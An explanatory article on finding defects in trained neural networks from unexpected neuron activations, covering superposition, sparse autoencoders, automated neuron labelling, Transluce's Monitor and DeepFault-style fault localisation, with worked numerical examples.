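# Finding defects in a trained neural network from unexpected neuron activations

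## What is a unit's activation, and when is it unexpected?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations are called weights, and they are set by training. The training procedure runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. An image classifier outputs a label for a picture. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. No programmer writes down the rule by which either network decides, so an engineer can't look up the rule to check whether it is sound.

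The engineer can, however, record the network's intermediate numbers. Some are large on inputs where nobody would have predicted it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks work internally, treat these surprises as possible clues to a defect, which is a property of the trained network that makes it decide wrongly, or rightly for a reason that will fail on other inputs. How good the clue is depends on what the number measures and what people had reason to expect.

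### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron is a single computing element of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias)

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example without a bias. Inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another neuron with the same inputs but weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92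 reaches −3.018, which the ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.7 would have made the first neuron's activation zero too, because the bias sets how large the weighted sum must be for the neuron to fire.

A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. Many image classifiers apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a map with one activation per position. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the whole map or a single position in it; most of the work they discuss uses it for the whole map.

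Transformers, the usual kind of language model, have a further structure called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, with hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from this list, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the list is a running sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. The neurons are in the other layers, called MLP layers, each of which typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the list.

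Rotating the entire residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read and write it to match, would leave every output unchanged, so no individual number in the stream has a special meaning. Inside an MLP layer, the ReLU or a similar function acts on each number separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for numbers of this second kind.

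### A cow detector with a fault

Suppose the last step of a cow detector reads two units. One outputs 1 when the picture contains the shape of a cow, the other outputs 1 when it contains grass, and both output 0 otherwise. The detector computes

score = 1.0 × (cow shape) + 1.5 × (grass) − 1.2

and answers "cow" whenever the score is above zero.

| Photograph | Cow shape | Grass | Score | Answer | Right? |
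|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | cow | yes |
| Street, no cow | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | no cow | yes |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | no cow | no |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | cow | no |

People mostly photograph cows in fields, so a test set of 1,000 ordinary pictures might contain 490 of cows on grass, 490 with neither cows nor grass, 10 of cows on sand and 10 of empty meadows. The detector gets 980 right, an accuracy of 98%, and would score about the same on another thousand pictures from the same source. Neither score would show that it relies on grass to detect cows.

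The detector's internal activations reveal the fault from a single image of an empty meadow. The cow-shape unit reads 0, the grass unit reads 1, and the grass unit alone lifts the score over the threshold. The grass unit correctly fires on grass, but the next step gives it too much weight (1.5). In this toy detector, the weight can be read directly. In a real network, many layers may lie between a unit and the answer, so researchers have to estimate the unit's influence from gradients (attribution) or switch the unit off and see how the output changes (ablation).

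Real classifiers have made much the same mistake with cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 20.83% of the test images from camera sites it had trained on and 41.08% of those from new sites. Background is probably not the only cause, because the error still rose from 8.14% at the familiar sites to 19.56% at the new ones when the pictures were cropped to the animal. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites. The study did not look inside the network.

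### Why one neuron responds to several things

The toy's grass unit is easy to interpret because it responds to one thing, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that no subtle common property explained the mixture, since images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a web server. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier count by Geva and colleagues,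 who found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron, also in a small language model.

The leading explanation is that a network may have use for more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a network cannot give each concept its own neuron. It can instead give each concept a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

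Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five concepts were present together, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

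The pentagon also shows how concepts interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and as −0.81 along the two further away. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. But if two concepts on either side of a third appear together, the third reads 0.62 even though it is absent, and the two that are present read only 0.19 each. If the concepts rarely coincide, this interference does less harm than dropping three of them would. Still, it can make a unit fire for an absent concept even when neither mislabelled data nor a shortcut is the cause.

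Olah and colleagues found something similar in a full-sized classifier, InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that responds mostly to cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four concepts, one present at a time and each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the shared neuron. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof that random starting weights can leave some neurons mixed even when the network has more neurons than it needs. These results support the view in *From Approximation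 to Emergence* (2026) that polysemanticity is "not necessarily a training failure". A neuron that fires on both cats and cars is ordinary and, by itself, poor evidence of a defect.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, one can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that does this for one layer of the first. Its encoder computes a large set of new units from the layer's activations x, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

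fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each fᵢ is the activation of one SAE latent, and dᵢ is that latent's direction in the layer. Much of the literature calls latents "features". A latent's activation is calculated like a neuron's, from a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, but the SAE is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activity. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each input using only a few of its many latents.

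In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so a neuron-by-neuron search would miss most of these latents. One latent fires on programming errors in Python, C and Scheme, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose.

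It is less certain that SAEs find the concepts a network really uses. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theorem that a network with too few neurons ends up with a code from which sparse methods can in principle recover the underlying variables. However, when Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known concepts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

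Recent evidence has strengthened the case for studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, roughly as compact an explanation as SAE latents gave. There is a good case for using both. A neuron is an actual part of the network, but it often has several meanings. A latent tends to be easier to name, but it is an estimate by a second network, the SAE, which can have faults of its own, and latents don't capture whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

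### Four meanings of "unexpected"

Researchers describe an activation as odd in at least four senses, and each needs its own standard of comparison.

The simplest case is a unit that fires on the wrong subject. The subject can be wrong for the unit's label, as when a supposed cat neuron fires on a car. The baseline is then a survey of everything the unit normally responds to. Without that survey, the car may just be the second meaning of a polysemantic neuron. Templeton and colleagues found that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly almost only on mentions of the bridge, but weakly on other landmarks in San Francisco, so a weak response to the wrong subject is little evidence of anything unusual. The subject can also be wrong for the task. The grass unit in the cow detector fits its label, and its activation is unexpected only because a cow detector should not depend on grass.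 Here the baseline is somebody's judgement of which cues the task permits.

A unit may instead fire unusually strongly, unusually often, or never. Units differ in scale, so a unit has to be compared with its own activations over a large and varied sample. In one study that Feucht and Bau describe, a unit counts as highly active only when its activation is in the top 1% of its own activations. Every unit reaches that threshold 1% of the time by definition, so reaching it is not unexpected. Whether silence is unexpected depends on the size of the sample and on how rare the unit's trigger is. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire once in 10 million tokens, which applied to about 2% of latents in their smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest. But a latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would have only about a 1% chance of firing in such a sample.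 And a latent that is truly dead reflects a problem in how the SAE was trained, which may have nothing to do with the model.

Other units fire more when the model errs. To find them, a unit's average activation on mistakes should be compared with its average on correct answers for inputs of the same true class, because averaging across classes can hide the link. The cow detector makes 20 mistakes: 10 on cows on sand, where the grass unit's activation is 0, and 10 on empty meadows, where it is 1. The unit therefore averages 0.5 on mistakes. It also averages 0.5 on the 980 correct answers, half of which are for cows on grass and half for scenes with neither. These averages show no link to error, even though the grass unit is behind every mistake. But among pictures without a cow, the unit averages 1 on mistakes and 0 on correct answers, and among pictures with a cow, it averages 0 on mistakes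 and 1 on correct answers. Ideally, the inputs compared should also be similarly difficult, because a unit for darkness would also fire more on mistakes if dark pictures were simply harder.

Finally, a unit's activity may have changed after further training. Comparing two related models to find such changes is called model diffing, and it requires running the same inputs through both. It also requires an estimate of how much change is normal, since almost any further training will change many activations slightly. A second model given a similar amount of harmless training can provide this estimate. With SAE latents, a dictionary fitted to the old model may describe the new one less well, in which case part of the apparent change comes from the dictionary's poorer fit.

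### Three kinds of defect

An unexpected activation can come from quite different faults. An error in training is a mistake in the training process, such as wrong labels, corrupted or duplicated data, or a bad setting, like a cropping step that cuts the animal out of some of the pictures. The network may still have learned exactly what was in the data it was given.

A network can learn a shortcut even when its training data is entirely correct. It relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in that data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout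 but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned position. A network that used shape, position or even the number of white pixels would have passed the first test, so no test drawn from the same source as the training data could have shown which cue the network had learned.

A faulty decision rule combines relevant cues badly. For example, a cow detector might compute 0.7 × (horns) + 0.7 × (udder) − 1.0. Both cues are relevant to cows, but the rule requires both, so a hornless cow with an udder scores −0.3.

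These categories concern where a fault comes from, which we may not be able to tell from the weights alone. The grass weight of 1.5 could be a shortcut, learned because cows usually stand on grass, or an error in training, caused by careless annotators who labelled empty meadows "cow". The grass unit would behave identically in both cases. Someone has to check the training pictures to know whether to correct the labels or photograph cows on beaches.

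## How do researchers read what a unit responds to?

Researchers can't tell whether an activation is unexpected without knowing what the unit normally responds to. Unlike the grass unit in the toy cow detector, which came with a name, a real unit is identified only by its layer and index, so researchers have to name it themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers alone. A wrong name can make an ordinary activation look like a defect or hide a real defect.

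### Exemplars and synthetic images

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and keep those that activate the unit most strongly, called its exemplars. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, illustrates this with three snippets of text whose marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader can quickly guess that a unit with these exemplars responds to idioms.

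Pictures are harder, because each one contains many things at once. If a unit's top twenty pictures all show poodles on lawns, the unit could be responding to curly fur, to dogs in general or to grass. Feature visualisation tries to separate these by building an input from scratch. It starts from random noise, calculates how the unit's activation a would change with each pixel of the image x, and moves every pixel a small step η in the direction that raises the activation:

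x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

After many repetitions, the picture consists mostly of whatever excites the unit, and the lawn disappears if it didn't affect the unit. This is how Olah and colleagues could tell that their cat-and-car neuron responded to whiskers and car fronts as separate things. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that a person typically still has to inspect the pictures to decide whether they make sense. The method also suits images better than text because it relies on small changes, which can be made to a pixel's brightness but not to a word.

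### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the human reader with a set of annotated pictures called Broden. Annotators had marked which pixels of each picture belong to which concept. A unit in an image classifier has a map of activations across the picture, so the method can compare the area where the unit fires with the area that each concept covers. The measure is intersection over union:

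IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

Suppose a unit fires on 400 pixels, the annotators marked 500 pixels as grass, and 300 pixels are in both areas. The union is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 300 / 600 = 0.5. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. An engineer can then use the labels, instead of inspecting images, to list every unit in the cow detector that tracks grass.

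The method can only return annotated concepts, and Broden has about 1,200 of them. If nobody annotated watermarks or hospital film markers, a unit that responds to one will get the nearest available label, even if it fits poorly. This is a problem for finding defects, because many of the cues that matter are unexpected. Later methods relaxed the restriction. Compositional Explanations joins several concepts into one label, and CLIP-Dissect accepts any list of words as its vocabulary because it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

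### Descriptions written by a language model

For text, researchers have mostly used language models to write the labels. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. Willison reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that OpenAI then converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It clustered the embeddings and asked GPT-4 to name the clusters.

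In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce extended this approach to every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. They gathered exemplars from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums together, so its output can be negative or positive, and the team collected exemplars for both the highest and lowest values. One neuron reached its highest values on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

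A language model then read 10 to 20 of a neuron's exemplars, with the strongest tokens highlighted, and proposed a description. It did this 25 times for each neuron's highest activations and 25 times for its lowest. To choose among the descriptions, a second model, called a simulator, used each one to predict the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new snippets. Twenty of these were among the snippets that activated the neuron most strongly, and five were random. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

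One neuron in the last layer shows why scoring the candidate descriptions matters. Its exemplars included a legal notice in capitals, a bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. Another, which mentioned technical information or official documentation, scored 0.01, though a person skimming the exemplars could easily have chosen it. The highest-scoring description, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The letters "ab" occur in "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito", one word from each of these three exemplars.

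The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert on the team. This doesn't show that the model understands neurons better than the expert, because it tried 25 descriptions per neuron and the expert tried about three. The simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had not, the automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. A correlation of 0.61 means that the description accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the neuron's activation, on snippets that mostly came from the top of its activation range.

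### Monitor, a search for out-of-place concepts

In October 2024, Transluce also released Monitor, an interface that uses these descriptions to look for concepts that don't belong in a conversation. It is the most complete example so far of this kind of automated search.

Monitor records the activations of Llama's MLP neurons as the model processes a conversation. Since neurons differ in scale, it divides each activation by a value that the neuron very rarely exceeds (an extreme quantile of its activations). A result near 1 means the neuron is close to its maximum. Monitor then looks up the descriptions of the most active neurons, converts them to embeddings and clusters them by meaning. Its "AI linter", named after the tools that flag suspicious lines in code, shows the user clusters of at least three related neurons.

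Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe and six neurons fire. The numbers here are invented:

| Description | Activation | Extreme quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperatures | 1.80 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Flour and dough | 3.60 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
| Court rulings | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Judges and juries | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Legal appeals | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| The word "the" | 4.00 | 40.0 | 0.10 |

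Ranking by raw activation would put "the" first and court rulings last, whereas ranking by ratio puts "the" last. The linter would show the three legal neurons as a cluster but leave out the two baking neurons, because a cluster needs at least three. This minimum makes sense because one legal neuron firing on a recipe may just be polysemantic, and three are harder to dismiss that way.

The linter groups neurons by topic, but the user has to decide whether legal neurons should be active for a bread recipe, and find out whether they affect the answer or only fire alongside it. Monitor helps with the second task by letting people raise or lower the activations of whole groups of neurons. A defect may exist even when the display is empty. Choi and colleagues found that the linter sometimes fails to produce informative clusters, and a defect that involves only one or two neurons would not reach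 the threshold.

The descriptions can also mislead. Choi and colleagues saw neurons labelled "bible" fire on text that had nothing to do with the Bible. They suggest that superposition might explain this, in which case the misfiring could point to low-level causes of errors. But a neuron that seems to misfire may instead have the wrong label. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk from late 2024, Steinhardt described using Monitor to investigate why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

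### How a label can be wrong

Top exemplars show only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. A neuron that fires at full strength on scripture may also fire on numbered lists at a third of its maximum, but a description written from the top exemplars would omit the lists. Its firing on any numbered list would then seem unexpected, although nothing had gone wrong. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations below the range their descriptions cover. Ranking activations by closeness to the maximum would tend to place those activations lower.

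A label can also be wrong about a unit's strongest activations, because the exemplars share many features and the describer may pick the wrong one. Ji and colleagues focused their study on this problem. Their method, which they tested on image classifiers, has three stages.

The method first selects neurons with a clear preference. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, it divides the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations by the median. It excludes neurons with a ratio below 10, because they respond to nearly everything to a similar degree and the pictures that activate them most may reveal little. For each remaining neuron, it keeps the 20 pictures that activate it most.

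To form hypotheses, it then crops each picture to the part that activates the neuron most and groups similar crops, since one neuron may respond to several things. CLIP picks the two concepts that best fit each group.

The last stage checks the hypotheses on pictures that played no part in forming them. An image generator draws new pictures of each concept, and the method counts how many of them push the neuron above T, the threshold for the top 1% of its usual activations:

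activation rate = (generated pictures with activation above T) / (all generated pictures)

For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the method inferred two concepts from the same set of exemplars. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures of "small round beards" did so only 26% of the time. Anyone who accepted the beard label would not have expected the neuron to fire on a curly-haired animal without a beard. But ordinary pictures pass the activation threshold only about 1% of the time, so beards evidently have some connection with what the neuron detects, perhaps because bearded dogs often have curly coats.

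Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86% across ResNet-50, a larger classifier. CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods they tested, reached 58%, and Network Dissection reached 45%. The new method's lead is somewhat inflated because its verification stage discards every hypothesis with a below-average rate and then recalculates the mean on the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without that stage, the mean was 73%. That is still well above 58%, although leaving out neurons with no clear preference may account for part of the difference.

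The test also depends on the image generator. The mean rate fell to 75% for a classifier of satellite photographs, which the generator produces poorly, so a correct label might fail because the test pictures were bad. The test shows that curly coats excite the neuron, but not that the neuron responds only to them, since a neuron that responded to every dog would also pass.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this other half of the problem. For each of a neuron's top pictures, the method finds a similar picture on which the neuron responds only weakly, and shows both to the model that writes the label. If the neuron fires on a poodle but hardly at all on a greyhound, "dog" is too broad a label. The top pictures alone give no reason to prefer "curly coat" over "dog", because both labels fit all of them equally well.

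### What a unit does when it fires

Even an accurate description of when a unit fires doesn't explain how its firing affects the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that descriptions written from example texts can't explain this, however good they are, and they use the model's weights instead. An SAE latent has one set of weights for reading from the residual stream and another for writing back to it. Comparing the reading weights with the model's encoding of each token shows which tokens should activate the latent. Comparing the writing weights with the weights that produce the output shows which tokens the latent makes more likely.

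In two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. To check their reading, they set such latents to zero and measured the change in the score of the token that each one was supposed to promote. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, this change was larger than when they set a similar latent without a coherent set of tokens to zero. The other three quarters may still be meaningful, since a latent can, for instance, influence which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on without favouring any particular word.

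This distinction matters when judging whether an activation is out of place. When Llama answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one of the neurons that helps produce "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". That description has nothing to do with Texas, so the neuron looks like a fault, but its effect seems to be to help spell out the right answer.

### Neurons or SAE latents?

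Monitor works with plain neurons. Much of the research on language models uses SAE latents instead, on the view that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. The Austin example comes from a study by Arora and colleagues, who challenged that view with their result on singular and plural verbs. They also worked out why earlier researchers had concluded otherwise.

One reason is that earlier comparisons had measured the wrong numbers. They used the output of an MLP layer, after it has mixed its neurons together to write to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the set of units they needed shrank by a factor of about 100. SAE latents still did somewhat better. The rest of the gap closed when they changed the method of attribution. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two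 inputs, and the result can be noisy. Their alternative, RelP, replaces the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations that hold for the input in question, and needs only one calculation:

attribution = (change in the unit's activation between two inputs) × (gradient of the output with respect to the unit)

The two inputs might be "The parents" and "The parent", and the output is the model's preference for "are" over "is". To check that the highest-scoring units really account for the choice, Arora and colleagues set all the others to their average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

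faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen units − preference with none) / (preference in the full model − preference with none)

The faithfulness is 0.9 if the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, replacing every unit's activation with its average drops that preference to 0, and the chosen units alone restore it to 3.6. The team's 200 neurons scored close to 1.

This is good evidence that neurons work as well as SAE latents for locating a computation, at least on short sentences built from templates. Using neurons also avoids training an SAE and the errors that an SAE introduces. The evidence that people can interpret the neurons they find is weaker. For the Dallas question, the attribution step returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, though the other 234 also contributed to the answer. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably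 complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also found that changing the activation of one neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions they tried about state capitals. A tool that only displays groups of three could miss a fault in such a neuron unless its neighbours had similar descriptions.

### Where automated interpretation fails

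Latents are supposed to make up for their drawbacks by being easier to name. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how often automatic naming works. They took all 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with descriptions from three language models, and asked three experts to classify each latent as well explained or as one of four kinds of failure.

Estimates based on each expert's judgements put the share of well-explained latents between 45% and 51%. Most of the failures occurred because the latents fired on examples with no common pattern, so a better describer would not have helped. These percentages are rough because each expert judged only about 85 to 106 latents by hand, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 latents that one of them had relabelled with the help of a language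 model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' own labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23–0.29.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with fully automatic scoring is more useful for finding defects. When they let the automatic scores alone decide, 58% of the latents with no common pattern passed as well explained. An engineer who relied on those scores would label many latents that have no common pattern, and their activations would then seem unexpected wherever they fired.

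Some failures are visible only when two latents are compared. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second latent fired only on "state". The SAE had split one pattern between the two latents at an arbitrary point. The descriptions of both were accurate, but someone who looked only at the first might suspect that the model had a blind spot for "state".

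In newer systems, the language model acts as an agent that proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment and revises its explanation, rather than writing a single description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that such a system seemed to match human experts on six published tasks. The match was hard to interpret because the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and the language model may have memorized or guessed the published answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) finds that the main weakness is in testing. Stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted the evidence, but they often planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed to run. The paper recommends keeping those failed experiments visible for human review, because an explanation that never passed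 a test can sound as convincing as one that did.

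## How are units ranked by their link to errors?

Naming every unit is slow, and many of the names are unreliable. Engineers can skip this step if they have a test set with known answers. They record which units are active when the network is right and which are active when it is wrong, then look first at the units whose activity correlates with errors. Programmers have used a similar method to find faulty lines of code in ordinary software for about twenty years.

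### From lines of code to neurons

When a program fails some of its tests, a programmer can log which lines ran in each test. A line that ran in most of the failed tests and in few of the passed ones is a good place to start looking. Software engineers call this spectrum-based fault localisation. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, transferred it to neural networks. A neuron takes the place of a line of code, and a misclassified input counts as a failed test. The neuron has "run" if its activation is above a chosen threshold. Each neuron then has four counts:

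- af: failed tests on which it was active
- nf: failed tests on which it was inactive
- ap: passed tests on which it was active
- np: passed tests on which it was inactive

Eniser and colleagues tried three formulas that turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + ap / (ap + np)]

Ochiai = af / √[(af + nf) × (af + ap)]

D* = af³ / (ap + nf)

The exponent in D* is adjustable, and 3 is a common choice. Suppose a network fails 100 tests and passes 900, and three of its neurons behave as follows:

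| Neuron | Active on failed tests | Active on passed tests | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 180 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 982 |
| B | 90 | 810 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 889 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 10 |

Neuron A is active on 60% of the failures and 20% of the passes, so its Tarantula score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Its Ochiai score is 60 / √(100 × 240) = 0.39.

Tarantula ranks C first and Ochiai ranks it last. Tarantula depends only on how many times more often a neuron is active on failures than on passes. For C the ratio is nine to one (10% against 1.1%), so it ranks first even though it was silent on 90 of the 100 failures. That silence lowers its Ochiai score, which is the square root of two shares multiplied together: the share of all failures on which the neuron was active, and the share of its active cases that were failures. These are 0.1 and 0.5 for C, compared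 with 0.6 and 0.25 for A.

The more useful ranking depends on the fault. Unit C was active on 20 inputs, and the network failed on ten of them, compared with about two expected by chance. C is therefore strongly linked to a small group of errors, so it is the better unit to examine when looking for a narrow fault, while A is better for finding a fault that causes most of the errors.

Neuron B is active on 90% of failures and 90% of passes, so its activity gives no information about errors. Tarantula gives it the neutral score of 0.50, but Ochiai and D* both rank it above C. D* would even rank a neuron that is active on all 1,000 inputs above A, with a score of 1,111.

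The grass unit in the toy cow detector would be a problem for all three formulas. Its link to the errors disappears when they are counted over the whole test set, and Tarantula gives it a neutral 0.50. Eniser and colleagues scored neurons separately for each true class, which solves part of the problem. The grass unit then scores 1 among pictures without a cow, but 0 among pictures with one, even though its inactivity causes every mistake there. The formulas treat only activity as suspicious, so they miss units that cause errors by being inactive.

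*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) describes a method called NNrepair that can detect such a unit. NNrepair records which neurons are usually on and which are usually off when the network correctly classifies inputs from a given class. On a misclassified input, it flags every neuron that departs from this pattern in either direction.

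### Are the suspicious neurons faulty?

Eniser and colleagues tested their ranking on six small image classifiers. Three classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 95–97% accuracy, and three classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 70–76% accuracy. The ranking could not be checked against known defects, because nobody knew which neurons in these networks, if any, were defective.

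As an indirect test, the team took images that the network classified correctly and shifted the pixels to excite the most suspicious neurons, much as in feature visualisation. They changed each pixel by at most 10% of the range of pixel values and measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

In one of the digit networks, exciting the ten neurons with the highest Tarantula scores cut accuracy on these images from 100% to 23%, while exciting ten random neurons cut it to 75%. In the largest photograph network, the figures were 62% and 91%. Tarantula and Ochiai beat random choice in all six networks. D* beat it only in the digit networks, and in the largest photograph network it mostly picked neurons in the early layers. This may be partly because D* gives high scores to neurons that are active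 on nearly every input, but Eniser and colleagues left the question for later study.

The test does not establish their conclusion that the suspicious neurons had badly trained weights, because a sound neuron would pass it as easily as a faulty one. Suppose a neuron correctly detects a closed loop at the top of a digit, which is good evidence for a 9. Some people close the top of their 4s, and the network misreads those as 9s. Among pictures of 4s, the loop neuron is active on the errors and seldom on the correct answers, so it gets a high score. Shifting the pixels to excite it will make the network read more 4s as 9s, so the neuron passes the test.

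In the digit network above, exciting a single random neuron brought accuracy down to 59%, which is further evidence that the experiment measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron rather than whether the neuron is defective. Suspicious neurons do have more influence than random ones, and not just because they lie closer to the output, since the team spread the random neurons over the layers in a similar way. Showing that suspicious neurons are defective would require correcting their weights and checking that the original mistakes disappeared without new ones replacing them. *DeepFault* lists repair as future work.

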